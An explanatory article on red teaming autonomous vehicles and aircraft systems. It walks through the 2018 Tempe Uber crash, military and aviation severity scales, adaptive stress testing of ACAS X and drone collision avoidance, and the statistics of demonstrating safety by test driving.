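# Preventing catastrophic failures of autonomous systems through systematic AI red teaming

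## What is AI red teaming, and what counts as a catastrophic failure?

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave, with its owners' permission, so that they can fix the fault before it does harm. Much of the public discussion concerns chatbots, where a failure is usually text the system should not have produced. The stakes are higher for autonomous systems, which are machines that sense their surroundings, decide and act without a person approving each action. These include driverless cars, drones, many robots and some aircraft systems. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage.

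A red team's findings each describe a failure and the conditions needed to reproduce it. A report that a car braked for no visible reason becomes a finding only when it includes the car's speed, the lighting, the positions of other road users and the software version, so that an engineer can reproduce the braking.

### From war games to AI

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the method to the Prussian military's tactical war games in the early nineteenth century. It traces the colour to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the Pentagon set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that turned red teaming from an ad hoc exercise into a systematic way of challenging plans and assumptions.

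Computer security adopted the idea early. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an operating system that preceded Unix. Rick Howard, on the security news service The CyberWire, described Anderson's 1972 report as still the basis of penetration testing. The current official definition, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *red team*, describes a group that has permission to imitate a possible attacker and try that attacker's methods on an organisation's defences. The group aims to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders.

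AI developers borrowed the term. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's use of outside red teamers to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has since started a programme called SABER to red-team battlefield AI. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, gave the practice an official definition. NIST still uses the core of that definition for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which it describes as an organised search for "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and together with the developers. This wording no longer mentions an adversary. The order added that testers mostly use adversarial methods, but it didn't require a real enemy. That wider sense suits cars and aircraft, because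 many of their failures happen without an attack.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of computer security red teaming rather than a separate field, and that AI red teams would test more thoroughly if they also examined the parts of a system that contain no AI. This argument is especially strong for vehicles, where the learned components work alongside brakes, timers, fallback rules and people.

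Red teaming overlaps with ordinary testing, penetration testing and formal verification. In ordinary testing, engineers check that a system meets its specification on cases they chose in advance. Red teamers start from a failure they want to produce and look for conditions that cause it, often using search algorithms. Penetration testers look for any way into a computer system, whereas a red team pursues a particular harm or imitates a particular opponent. A red team working against an autonomous system may never touch its computers, because an altered road sign or a badly timed pedestrian can be enough to cause a failure. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system obeys a stated rule for every input in a stated range. The proof covers cases no tester thought of, but it holds only for the rule and the model the engineers wrote down.

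### How one error travels to a death

An autonomous system works as a chain of components. Sensors measure the surroundings, and perception software turns the measurements into labelled objects. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, and planning software chooses a path and a speed. Actuators (brakes, steering, motors) carry out the plan. In many systems, a human is ready to take over. An early error hurts someone only if nothing later in the chain stops it.

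A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows such a chain unusually clearly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reproduces the vehicle's data almost second by second. Uber's self-driving division had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own experimental driving system. The SUV was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road, with an operator behind the wheel, when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross shortly before 10 p.m. where there was no crosswalk.

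The SUV's sensors worked. It carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system reported no sensor fault, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

Perception failed first. The software initially labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object). The label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, back to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and to "bicycle" again at 1.2 seconds. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. A correct and steady label would have stopped the sequence of failures at its start, although a wrong one need not have been fatal.

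The changing labels became fatal because of how the software predicted movement. It forecast an object's path from its recent track and a typical goal for its label. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a lane would probably continue along that lane. Each time the label changed, the software erased the track. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily towards the SUV's lane as either a new, stationary object or traffic moving along the next lane. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The obvious fix was to keep the track when the label changed, and Uber did this after the crash.

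The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the lost track affected the SUV's chance of stopping. The system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so it needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From about 20 m/s (44.6 mph), the SUV would have covered some 26 metres in that time and slowed to about 15 m/s. Stopping from there would have taken another 15²/(2 × 7), or roughly 16 metres, for a total of about 42 metres. The SUV was nearly 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, so a correct forecast at that moment would have left just enough room to stop, if the brakes responded at once. By the time the software placed her fully in the SUV's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, the distance had shrunk to about 22 metres.

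Planning then used up most of the remaining time. The software's plan from 0.3 seconds earlier to steer around her no longer worked, and avoiding her now required harder braking than the limits allowed. In such an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated an alternative, or until the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, needless manoeuvres. That worry was reasonable, but the system didn't alert the operator to the delay, even though the operator was the main safeguard while it lasted.

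After the delay, another rule let the system brake to its limit only if doing so could avoid the collision altogether. If the collision was unavoidable, the system sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber later changed this rule too.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The SUV avoided her in 17 and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the result probably overstates the system's performance.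 Even so, the NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and judged that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works.

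Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, but those ordinary trips either had not revealed the flaw or had not led anyone to fix it. A red team could have simulated the crossing and varied the pedestrian's speed and angle until the software began switching labels. It would have needed to test the whole system, though, because testing the perception software alone would have revealed a wrong label but not that changing the label erased the pedestrian's tracking history.

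### The working vocabulary

Safety engineers would say that Uber's SUV carried a hazard. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. On every trip, the SUV was unable to forecast the path of someone crossing away from a crosswalk, but this did harm only when such a person appeared and the other safeguards also failed.

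The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped routes at speeds up to 45 mph, including at night, but excluded highways and heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within all of these limits. A list of roads, speeds and weather does not cover what people on those roads may do, so testers who check only the listed conditions can miss cases like this one.

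A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system in operation and can stop or override it. Volvo's emergency braking would have served much the same purpose if it had stayed on. A regression test is one that engineers repeat after every change to check that an old failure has not returned. In this case, they would test each new software version with a simulated pedestrian crossing the vehicle's path with a bicycle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the Tempe trials would have needed evidence that a lone operator would keep watching the road, and the glance data suggest that this claim would have been very hard to support.

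### Accidents and attacks

Nobody intended the Tempe crash, but an attacker could target the same links by feeding false signals to a sensor, changing an object's appearance so that the perception software mislabels it, or sending commands straight to the motors. Engineers can try to estimate how often ordinary traffic produces a given accident. But an attacker can pick the worst circumstances and repeat them, so a failure that would happen by chance once in ten million miles could happen every day once somebody knows how to cause it.

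A security exercise starts with a threat model, which states who might attack, what they know, what they can access and what they want. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning along similar lines, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues start with a broader question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Because it includes "or what", the question can cover accidents as well as attacks.

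Red teaming works for both accidents and attacks because testers search for largely the same thing in each case, the conditions under which the chain fails from end to end. The same repair often works for both too. Keeping an object's track when its label flickers helps whether the cause is darkness or a painted pattern. Some repairs address only one, as when encrypting a drone's command link keeps out an intruder but doesn't help in fog. Official definitions, however, separate the two. The Department of Defense limits "mishap" to unintentional harm, while NIST defines a red team purely by the adversary it imitates. An organisation that assigns its work along those lines can easily leave no one responsible for a failure that is both an accident risk and an opening for attack.

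### Two official meanings of "catastrophic"

The Department of Defense's safety standard sorts possible mishaps into four categories of severity. The most severe, "catastrophic", covers mishaps that could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Losing a $10 million drone therefore counts, even if nobody is near it. The next category, "critical", includes permanent partial disability, injuries that could hospitalize at least three people, and losses from $1 million up to $10 million. In the standard, "safety-critical" covers both categories.

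Probability has its own scale, from "frequent" down to "improbable" (generally less than one in a million), with a further level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. Severity and probability together determine the level of risk. An improbable catastrophic mishap still counts as a medium risk, and training and warnings cannot move a hazard to the "eliminated" level.

Civil aviation reserves the word "catastrophic" for more severe failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on certifying large aeroplanes, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody should expect it to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. Its average probability must be on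 the order of 1 × 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. No single failure may cause it. The rule behind the guidance, which the agency revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), also requires manufacturers to limit the risk from pairs of failures when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight.

The Tempe crash was catastrophic by the military definition. A single death outside the flight crew would rank one step lower on the aviation scale, as "hazardous", where the allowed probability is up to a hundred times higher. The FAA wrote its scale for airliners. The military threshold fits cars, drones and robots better because they mostly endanger one person or a few at a time.

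The aviation figure is also limited, as the Tempe crash shows. A probability per hour suits parts that wear out or break, but nothing on Uber's SUV had broken, because the software did what its designers had built it to do. A flaw in requirements or design appears whenever the right circumstances arise, and how often they arise depends on what the vehicle encounters on the road. The FAA treats its numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement, and for complex, highly integrated systems it expects manufacturers to add disciplined methods for catching such errors.

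## How do testers search for failures that almost never happen?

At the highest rate of catastrophic failure that civil aviation allows, one computer simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time would take 114 years on average to produce one such failure. Nearly all the simulated flights would be uneventful, so testers rely on search algorithms, which choose the conditions of each run and use the result to bring later runs closer to failure.

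### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) divides this work into three tasks that share a set-up. A simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. Testers vary the disturbances, meaning anything outside the system's control, such as wind, sensor noise or another driver's behaviour. A sequence of disturbances x produces a sequence of events f(x), and the run is a failure if those events break a stated safety rule.

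Falsification searches for any x that breaks the rule. Most-likely-failure analysis searches for the x with the highest probability, p(x), among those that break it. The remaining task is to estimate how often failures would occur if disturbances arose at their natural rates. This requires separate statistical methods because a search for failures finds far more of them than chance would.

Falsification begins with a rule precise enough for a computer to check. For example, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment, which would count as a near mid-air collision. The search also needs a measure of how close a safe run came to breaking the rule. A common one is robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies the rule. For the aircraft rule, the computer subtracts 500 from the horizontal distance and 100 from the vertical distance at each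 moment and takes the larger result. The robustness is the smallest of these values over the whole run, and it is negative if there was a near collision. If two aircraft pass 300 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet apart vertically, the two results are −200 and 80, so the margin is 80 feet.

Robustness can mislead a search. When the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the margin at that moment is 2,500 feet whether their vertical separation is 50 feet or 400, so bringing them closer in height doesn't reduce it. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate the measure in this way. Rescaling helps, but testers first need to know each quantity's range.

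Given such a measure, the simplest approach is to treat the whole sequence of disturbances as one guess and keep improving it. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, combine and mutate the most dangerous sequences found so far. They require little from the simulator, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. With ten options at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences. Path-planning algorithms instead build a run piece by piece, extending a tree of situations towards ones not yet reached. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab describes a search of this kind that tested an adaptive cruise control and found failures in which the car in front moved in complicated ways that random sampling would rarely produce.

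These searches scale to much larger systems than formal verification does, but they cannot prove that a system has no failures. Falsification has the added weakness of accepting any failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment, causing a simulated collision that no change to the test car's software could prevent.

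Testers can avoid filling a report with very unlikely failures by searching for the most likely one. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons to look for it. It reveals a weakness that engineers can repair, and its probability is an upper limit on that of any other failure. Because this limit applies to each sequence of events separately, a system can still fail often if very many unlikely sequences lead to failure.

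### Ten small errors or one large one

A small calculation shows why the most likely failure can surprise an engineer. Suppose ten independent disturbances push a vehicle sideways during a run. Each follows a standard normal distribution, so its average is 0 and about two-thirds of its values lie between −1 and 1. The vehicle fails if the ten add up to 10 or more.

The sum has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16, so failure requires a result 3.16 standard deviations above average. Plain random sampling produces a failure about once in 1,280 runs.

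The most probable failure comes from ten disturbances of 1, rather than one violent gust of 10. The probability density of a sequence is proportional to exp(−½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀²)), so it falls as the sum of the squares rises. One disturbance of 10 and nine of 0 have squares that add up to 100, which gives e⁻⁵⁰. Five disturbances of 2 and five of 0 give e⁻¹⁰. Ten disturbances of 1 give e⁻⁵, which makes them about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ times as probable as the single gust. Every other sequence that reaches 10 is less probable than ten disturbances of 1, because any unevenness increases the sum of the squares.

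The most likely failure is therefore a run of ten small errors in the same direction. Each error is ordinary, since a standard normal value exceeds 1 about 16% of the time. An engineer who tested one disturbance at a time could set each to 5, a value exceeded only once in 3.5 million random draws, and the vehicle would pass every test.

In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, NASA researchers Lipkis and Agogino (2023) simulated a similar case, in which a small aircraft approaches a runway through gusts over ten time steps and fails if it lands too far from the centreline. They made the aircraft unable to correct its course so that they could calculate the exact probability of failure, about 4 in 10 trillion. None of 100 random approaches failed, and random sampling would need more than a trillion approaches, on average, to produce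 one failure. A learning algorithm trained on 25,000 approaches found both ways to fail, a sustained push to the left and a sustained push to the right.

### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

That algorithm was a form of adaptive stress testing, which searches in simulation for the most probable sequence of events that leads to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, introduced the method in 2015. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Here the program controls the simulated environment and scores well when the system under test fails in a believable way.

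Koren and colleagues describe a version for a driverless car. The car is 35 metres from a crosswalk and travelling at 11.2 m/s (25 mph) when a pedestrian begins to cross at 1 m/s. The simulator must reset to this starting point, advance one time step, and detect when a collision or the time limit has ended the run. The testers don't need access to the car's software.

At each step, the program chooses how the pedestrian moves and how large the car's sensor errors are. A disturbance model assigns a probability to each choice. Continuing to walk at a steady pace gets a high probability, and suddenly sprinting backwards gets a very low one. Engineers can build this model from recorded data or expert judgement.

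The score then combines two aims, to reach a failure and to stay probable. In Lee and colleagues' formulation:

- A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus.
- A run that ends safely loses points in proportion to how far it was from failure, such as the closest distance between two aircraft.
- Every step before the end adds the logarithm of the probability of that step's disturbance.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the running total measures how likely the whole sequence is. In the ten-disturbance example, ignoring a constant, the penalty would be 5 points for the run of small errors and 50 for the single gust.

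The penalty for a safe ending has to outweigh all of this. In the crosswalk example, it is 100,000 points plus 10,000 times the final distance in metres between car and pedestrian, so a run that ends with them 3 metres apart loses 130,000 points. Even a very unlikely collision scores better than that, and more probable collisions score better than less probable ones. The distance term matters most early on, before the program has caused any collision, because it rewards runs that come closer to one.

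Lee and colleagues do not rank failures by severity, so a car that nudges a pedestrian at walking pace counts the same as one that hits the pedestrian at full speed. Testers who care mainly about catastrophes have to define failure more narrowly, for instance by counting only impacts above a certain speed.

To find high-scoring runs, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the start of the run, and each branch is a choice of disturbance. On each pass, the algorithm follows existing branches and takes, at every fork, the one with the highest value of

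Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average score of earlier runs through that branch, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the branch, and c sets how adventurous the search is. The second term favours neglected branches and shrinks as the algorithm tries them. On reaching a situation that is not in the tree, the algorithm adds it, finishes the run with random disturbances from the model, and updates the averages along the route. Over thousands of passes, it concentrates on the sequences that look most dangerous.

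Some disturbances, such as an aircraft's rate of turn, can take infinitely many values, and a search that tried a new value every time would yield little information about any of them. The algorithm therefore adds branches slowly. With Lee and colleagues' settings, a fork visited 100 times could have about 25 branches.

Commercial or government software often arrives as a finished program whose internal state testers cannot see or save. Lee and colleagues solved this problem by having the search algorithm choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, which determine the "random" values it produces. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the algorithm can return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led there. The search outputs a list of seeds, which an engineer with the same simulator can use to replay the failure exactly.

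Later versions replace the tree with deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns which disturbance to apply in each situation. Lipkis and Agogino point out that a tree is useful only for the starting point it was grown from, whereas a trained network can produce failures from many starting points. But the network needs the simulation's state as input, so testers who can control only the seeds may still need the tree.

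Lipkis and Agogino also point out that the basic method tends to return the same failure many times. Given enough training, its ten best results will all be slight variations on the most likely failure. Testers usually compensate by starting the search from many different situations, but this wastes computing time and doesn't guarantee that those starting points will lead to every kind of failure.

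### Finding what a new version does worse

Engineers who replace a working system want to know whether the new one fails in situations the old one would have handled. Differential adaptive stress testing searches for those situations. Unlike a regression test, it can reveal a new failure that an update has introduced.

Lee and colleagues run two otherwise identical simulators with the same seeds, one containing the new system and the other containing the old. A run earns the bonus if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one does. The score also rises as the new system comes closer to failure and as the old one stays further from it. The log probabilities from both simulators are added to the score, so more probable events still score higher.

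Testers could instead run an ordinary search on the new system and replay each failure on the old one. This works, but because the old system's behavior wouldn't guide the search, it might mostly find failures that both systems share. The differential method has a complication too, because once the two systems respond differently, their aircraft are in different places and the same seed can produce different disturbances. The two encounters therefore start the same but may diverge.

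### The ACAS X stress tests

Lee and colleagues tried both methods on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the FAA was developing to replace the existing TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Equipped aircraft exchange messages so that two of them do not move the same way. ACAS X was safer on average. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions occurred in 3.6 of every 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 with TCAS. The researchers ran the stress tests to learn why near mid-air collisions still occurred with ACAS X.

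Two-aircraft encounters began from positions that were likely to lead to trouble, supplied by a statistical model based on US radar data. Three-aircraft encounters began with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre. The simulated sensors had no noise. Pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled the pilots' turns and speed throughout, and their climbs and descents whenever they were not yet following an instruction.

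The number of runs below comes from multiplying the number of encounters by the search passes for each.

| Search by Lee and colleagues | Starting encounters | Simulated runs | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 200,000 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 100,000 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 8.1 million pairs | 28 of the 27,000 best paths, from 10 encounters |
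| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 8.1 million pairs | 39 of the 27,000 best paths, from 22 encounters |

The 18% and 25% measure how often the search succeeded from difficult starting points. They don't directly measure how often aircraft would nearly collide in service. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters were not necessarily safe, since the search may have missed a failure. Still, it clearly outperformed random sampling. When Lee and colleagues gave both methods equal time on the same laptop, the tree search found more near collisions as the time limit grew, while random sampling found none at any limit they tried.

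Many of the two-aircraft failures were mainly due to timing. In one, ACAS X issued a climb instruction, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but because of the pilot's delay the correction came too late. In other cases an aircraft turned unusually fast, a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the instruction before obeying it, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Few of the near collisions had a single cause. In the first example, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover.

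The three-aircraft tests exposed a flaw in the coordination logic. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs to settle which will climb and which will descend. If one aircraft receives contradictory messages from the other two, it normally stays level and lets them go around it. The search found encounters in which all three aircraft received contradictory messages and got the same instruction, so none gained height relative to the others. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. The result is still good evidence for the method, because the search found a design flaw without using any information about how the coordination worked.

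The differential search showed the drawbacks that came with ACAS X's advantages. ACAS X tends to issue instructions later than TCAS, which reduces needless alerts. In one of its failures, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS issued instructions to both aircraft early enough to keep them apart, but ACAS X issued them too late for the climbing aircraft to level off in time. In several encounters where only TCAS failed, the pilots' delay meant that each instruction took effect after the aircraft had already crossed in altitude, so obeying it brought them back together. In one encounter they crossed three times.

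The number of starting encounters, 22 against 10, is the better basis for comparing the two systems, because the search could return up to ten similar paths from one start. Both numbers are small, but the comparison favours ACAS X, as the much larger random simulations did. Lee and colleagues gave the findings to the ACAS X developers during the design process.

They judged nearly all the failures to be very rare in practice, and gave each a probability density from the radar-based model, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the timing failure. Lipkis and Agogino argue that such a figure has no useful meaning and that readers can easily mistake it for evidence of very low risk. The ten-disturbance example supports their argument. Its most likely failure has a density of about 7 × 10⁻⁷, yet the vehicle fails in about 8 of every 10,000 runs, a figure over a thousand times larger, because countless nearby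 sequences also lead to failure. Densities also depend on units. If the ten disturbances were measured in metres, restating them in centimetres would divide the density by 10²⁰ without making the vehicle any safer. Nor can densities be compared between encounters of different lengths, such as 36 and 48 seconds, because the density for the longer one is a product of more factors.

### The small-drone version

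NASA later tested ACAS sXu, a version for small drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. In January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues presented *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, which defined a near collision for these smaller aircraft as an approach within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which they found performed significantly better.

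They also gave the search no hints, because independent testing exists largely to find problems that nobody suspected, and a search that starts from the designers' worries may overlook the same things the designers did. Testers who rely on random sampling often steer it towards the situations they suspect, since otherwise they would find nothing.

Slides for Lipkis and Agogino's 2023 work describe a search that controlled each drone's turning, vertical speed and forward acceleration. The simulated drones took one second to begin following an instruction. The trained network produced a near collision in 97% of its attempts against ACAS sXu. At that rate, a trained network can supply engineers with a nearly unlimited number of failures to study. The rate can't be compared with the 18% for the ACAS X prototype, because the aircraft, the delay, the definition of failure and the search method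 were all different.

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extends adaptive stress testing to software that learned, through deep reinforcement learning, to keep aircraft apart. The method needs little adjustment for such software because it doesn't require testers to understand the system's internal rules.

### Red vehicles on the road

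In driving, the most natural adversary is other traffic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, trained "red" vehicles to make a simulated driverless car crash. In their starting scenario, the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the car has to brake or swerve. The group had previously trained a driving program that crashed in only 5% of runs of this scenario. In the new study, they used reinforcement learning to control the vehicle ahead and, in a second version, several surrounding vehicles as well.

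The red vehicles earned points for collisions and for getting dangerously close. A filter removed any action that would break traffic rules or cause a deliberate crash. The vehicles lost points for failing to interfere, for example when the car changed lanes and a red vehicle did nothing.

With one red vehicle, the collision rate rose from 5% to between 37% and 75%, depending on the learning algorithm. With several, it ranged from 55% to 85%. The method that combined the filter with the penalty for inaction produced the highest rate in both cases, so keeping the red vehicles within the rules did not make them less dangerous.

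The increase was probably so large because the driving program had learned to deal with one simple threat. Chen and colleagues note that the vehicle ahead only slowed down in the original scenario, so the car could easily find an effective response. A low collision rate there was weak evidence of how the car would handle one driver braking while another closes the gap in the next lane.

The 85% figure is much weaker evidence about driverless cars on real roads. It comes from one research program in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and Chen and colleagues plan to repeat the work in more realistic simulators and other kinds of traffic. The red vehicles could also share information with one another, which ordinary drivers cannot do. Most importantly, the red vehicles' score had no term for probability. The filter kept their actions legal, but a legal manoeuvre can still be one that no real driver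 would make, and several such manoeuvres in perfect coordination are even less likely. In Corso and colleagues' terms, the method was falsification with traffic rules added.

### If any car can crash, what has a search found?

One objection to collision rates of 85% and 97% is that a hostile enough environment can make any vehicle crash. If so, testers learn more about the adversary than about the vehicle from a successful search. Lee and colleagues largely accept the premise, which is why they look for probable failures. Weighting failures by probability ranks a plausible run of small errors far above a last-second swerve.

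That reply depends on how accurate the disturbance model is. Koren and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. If testers had left jaywalkers out of their model of pedestrians, as Uber left them out of its software's design, the model would have given the fatal crossing in Tempe a probability close to zero, and the search would have rejected it as unrealistic.

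A model can also include every behaviour but be wrong about how they combine. Suppose each pair of disturbances in the ten-disturbance example has a correlation of 0.1, as successive gusts of wind are usually related. The standard deviation of their sum rises from 3.16 to 4.36, and the vehicle fails in about 1.1% of runs, 14 times as often as before. If an engineer assumed the disturbances were independent, the simulator's results would not show this increase.

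This kind of error affects the search less than it affects random sampling. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, explain that sampling uses the disturbance model to generate every run, so a small error in the model can greatly change what testers see. In adaptive stress testing, the model only contributes to the score, and the search can still try sequences to which the model assigns low probability. In the example, the most likely failure is ten disturbances of 1 with or without the correlation. The engineer would find the right failure but badly underestimate how often it happens.

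Errors can also make a harmless case look important. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early traffic warnings that ACAS X gives real pilots. Those warnings make a sudden dive towards another aircraft even less likely than the model implied. In one differential test, they could not tell whether aircraft would ever reach the starting positions. They found both problems by examining the failures individually, which testers still need to do whatever scoring formula they use.

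Differential testing partly answers the objection while relying less on probabilities. If the old system avoids a collision that the new one does not, the collision was avoidable, and engineers have an example of a better response. Volvo made a similar comparison when it simulated the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on. But the method needs a second system that avoids the collision, and two systems with the same blind spot will both fail.

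Testers can also count a collision as a failure only when the test car is at fault. The Stanford AI Lab's overview mentions a set of driving rules that turns principles such as not rear-ending anyone into mathematical statements. A search that counted only collisions in which the test car broke such a rule would exclude those caused by the oncoming driver who swerves, whatever probability the model assigned to the swerve. It would also exclude collisions in which the test car followed the rules but a careful driver would have avoided the crash. Such a search might have missed the death in Tempe, because the woman was not at a crosswalk.

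## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

Whether a system is safe enough depends on how often it fails in ordinary use. A trained search network can cause a near collision in 97% of its attempts, but a regulator can't tell from that figure how often aircraft will nearly collide in service. The most direct way to find out is to run the system under ordinary conditions and count the failures, which takes an enormous amount of testing when failures are rare.

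### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing, and each trial had the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Any failure rate above 3/n would make a clean record over n trials even less likely, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For example, 3,000 clean trials support a claim of at most one failure per thousand. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass all n trials less than one time in twenty, not that the tested system is 95% likely to be safe.

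*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours. A new system would need to fly 3 × 650 million, or 1.95 billion, hours without a collision to demonstrate that rate. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so the test would take 26 years even if every jet carried the system. Demonstrating that the system meets the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, would take 40 years.

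The test would also reject most systems that are safe enough to pass. A system exactly as safe as today's would average three collisions in 1.95 billion hours and would have only a 5% chance of avoiding them all. To have an 80% chance of no collisions, its true collision rate would need to be about 13 times lower than the rate the test is meant to demonstrate. A single collision would raise the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7 and the required test time from 26 years to 41.

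Aviation researchers reduce the amount of testing needed by counting near mid-air collisions instead of actual collisions. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near collisions becomes a real one, so counting them provides at least ten times as much data. This works only if the new system doesn't change that ratio.

### Road deaths and the RAND estimate

The same calculation applies to cars. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the year's deaths at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 272 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*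 put the rate for the first half of the year at 1.02, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles.

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. From a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of showing that a fleet causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into public use.

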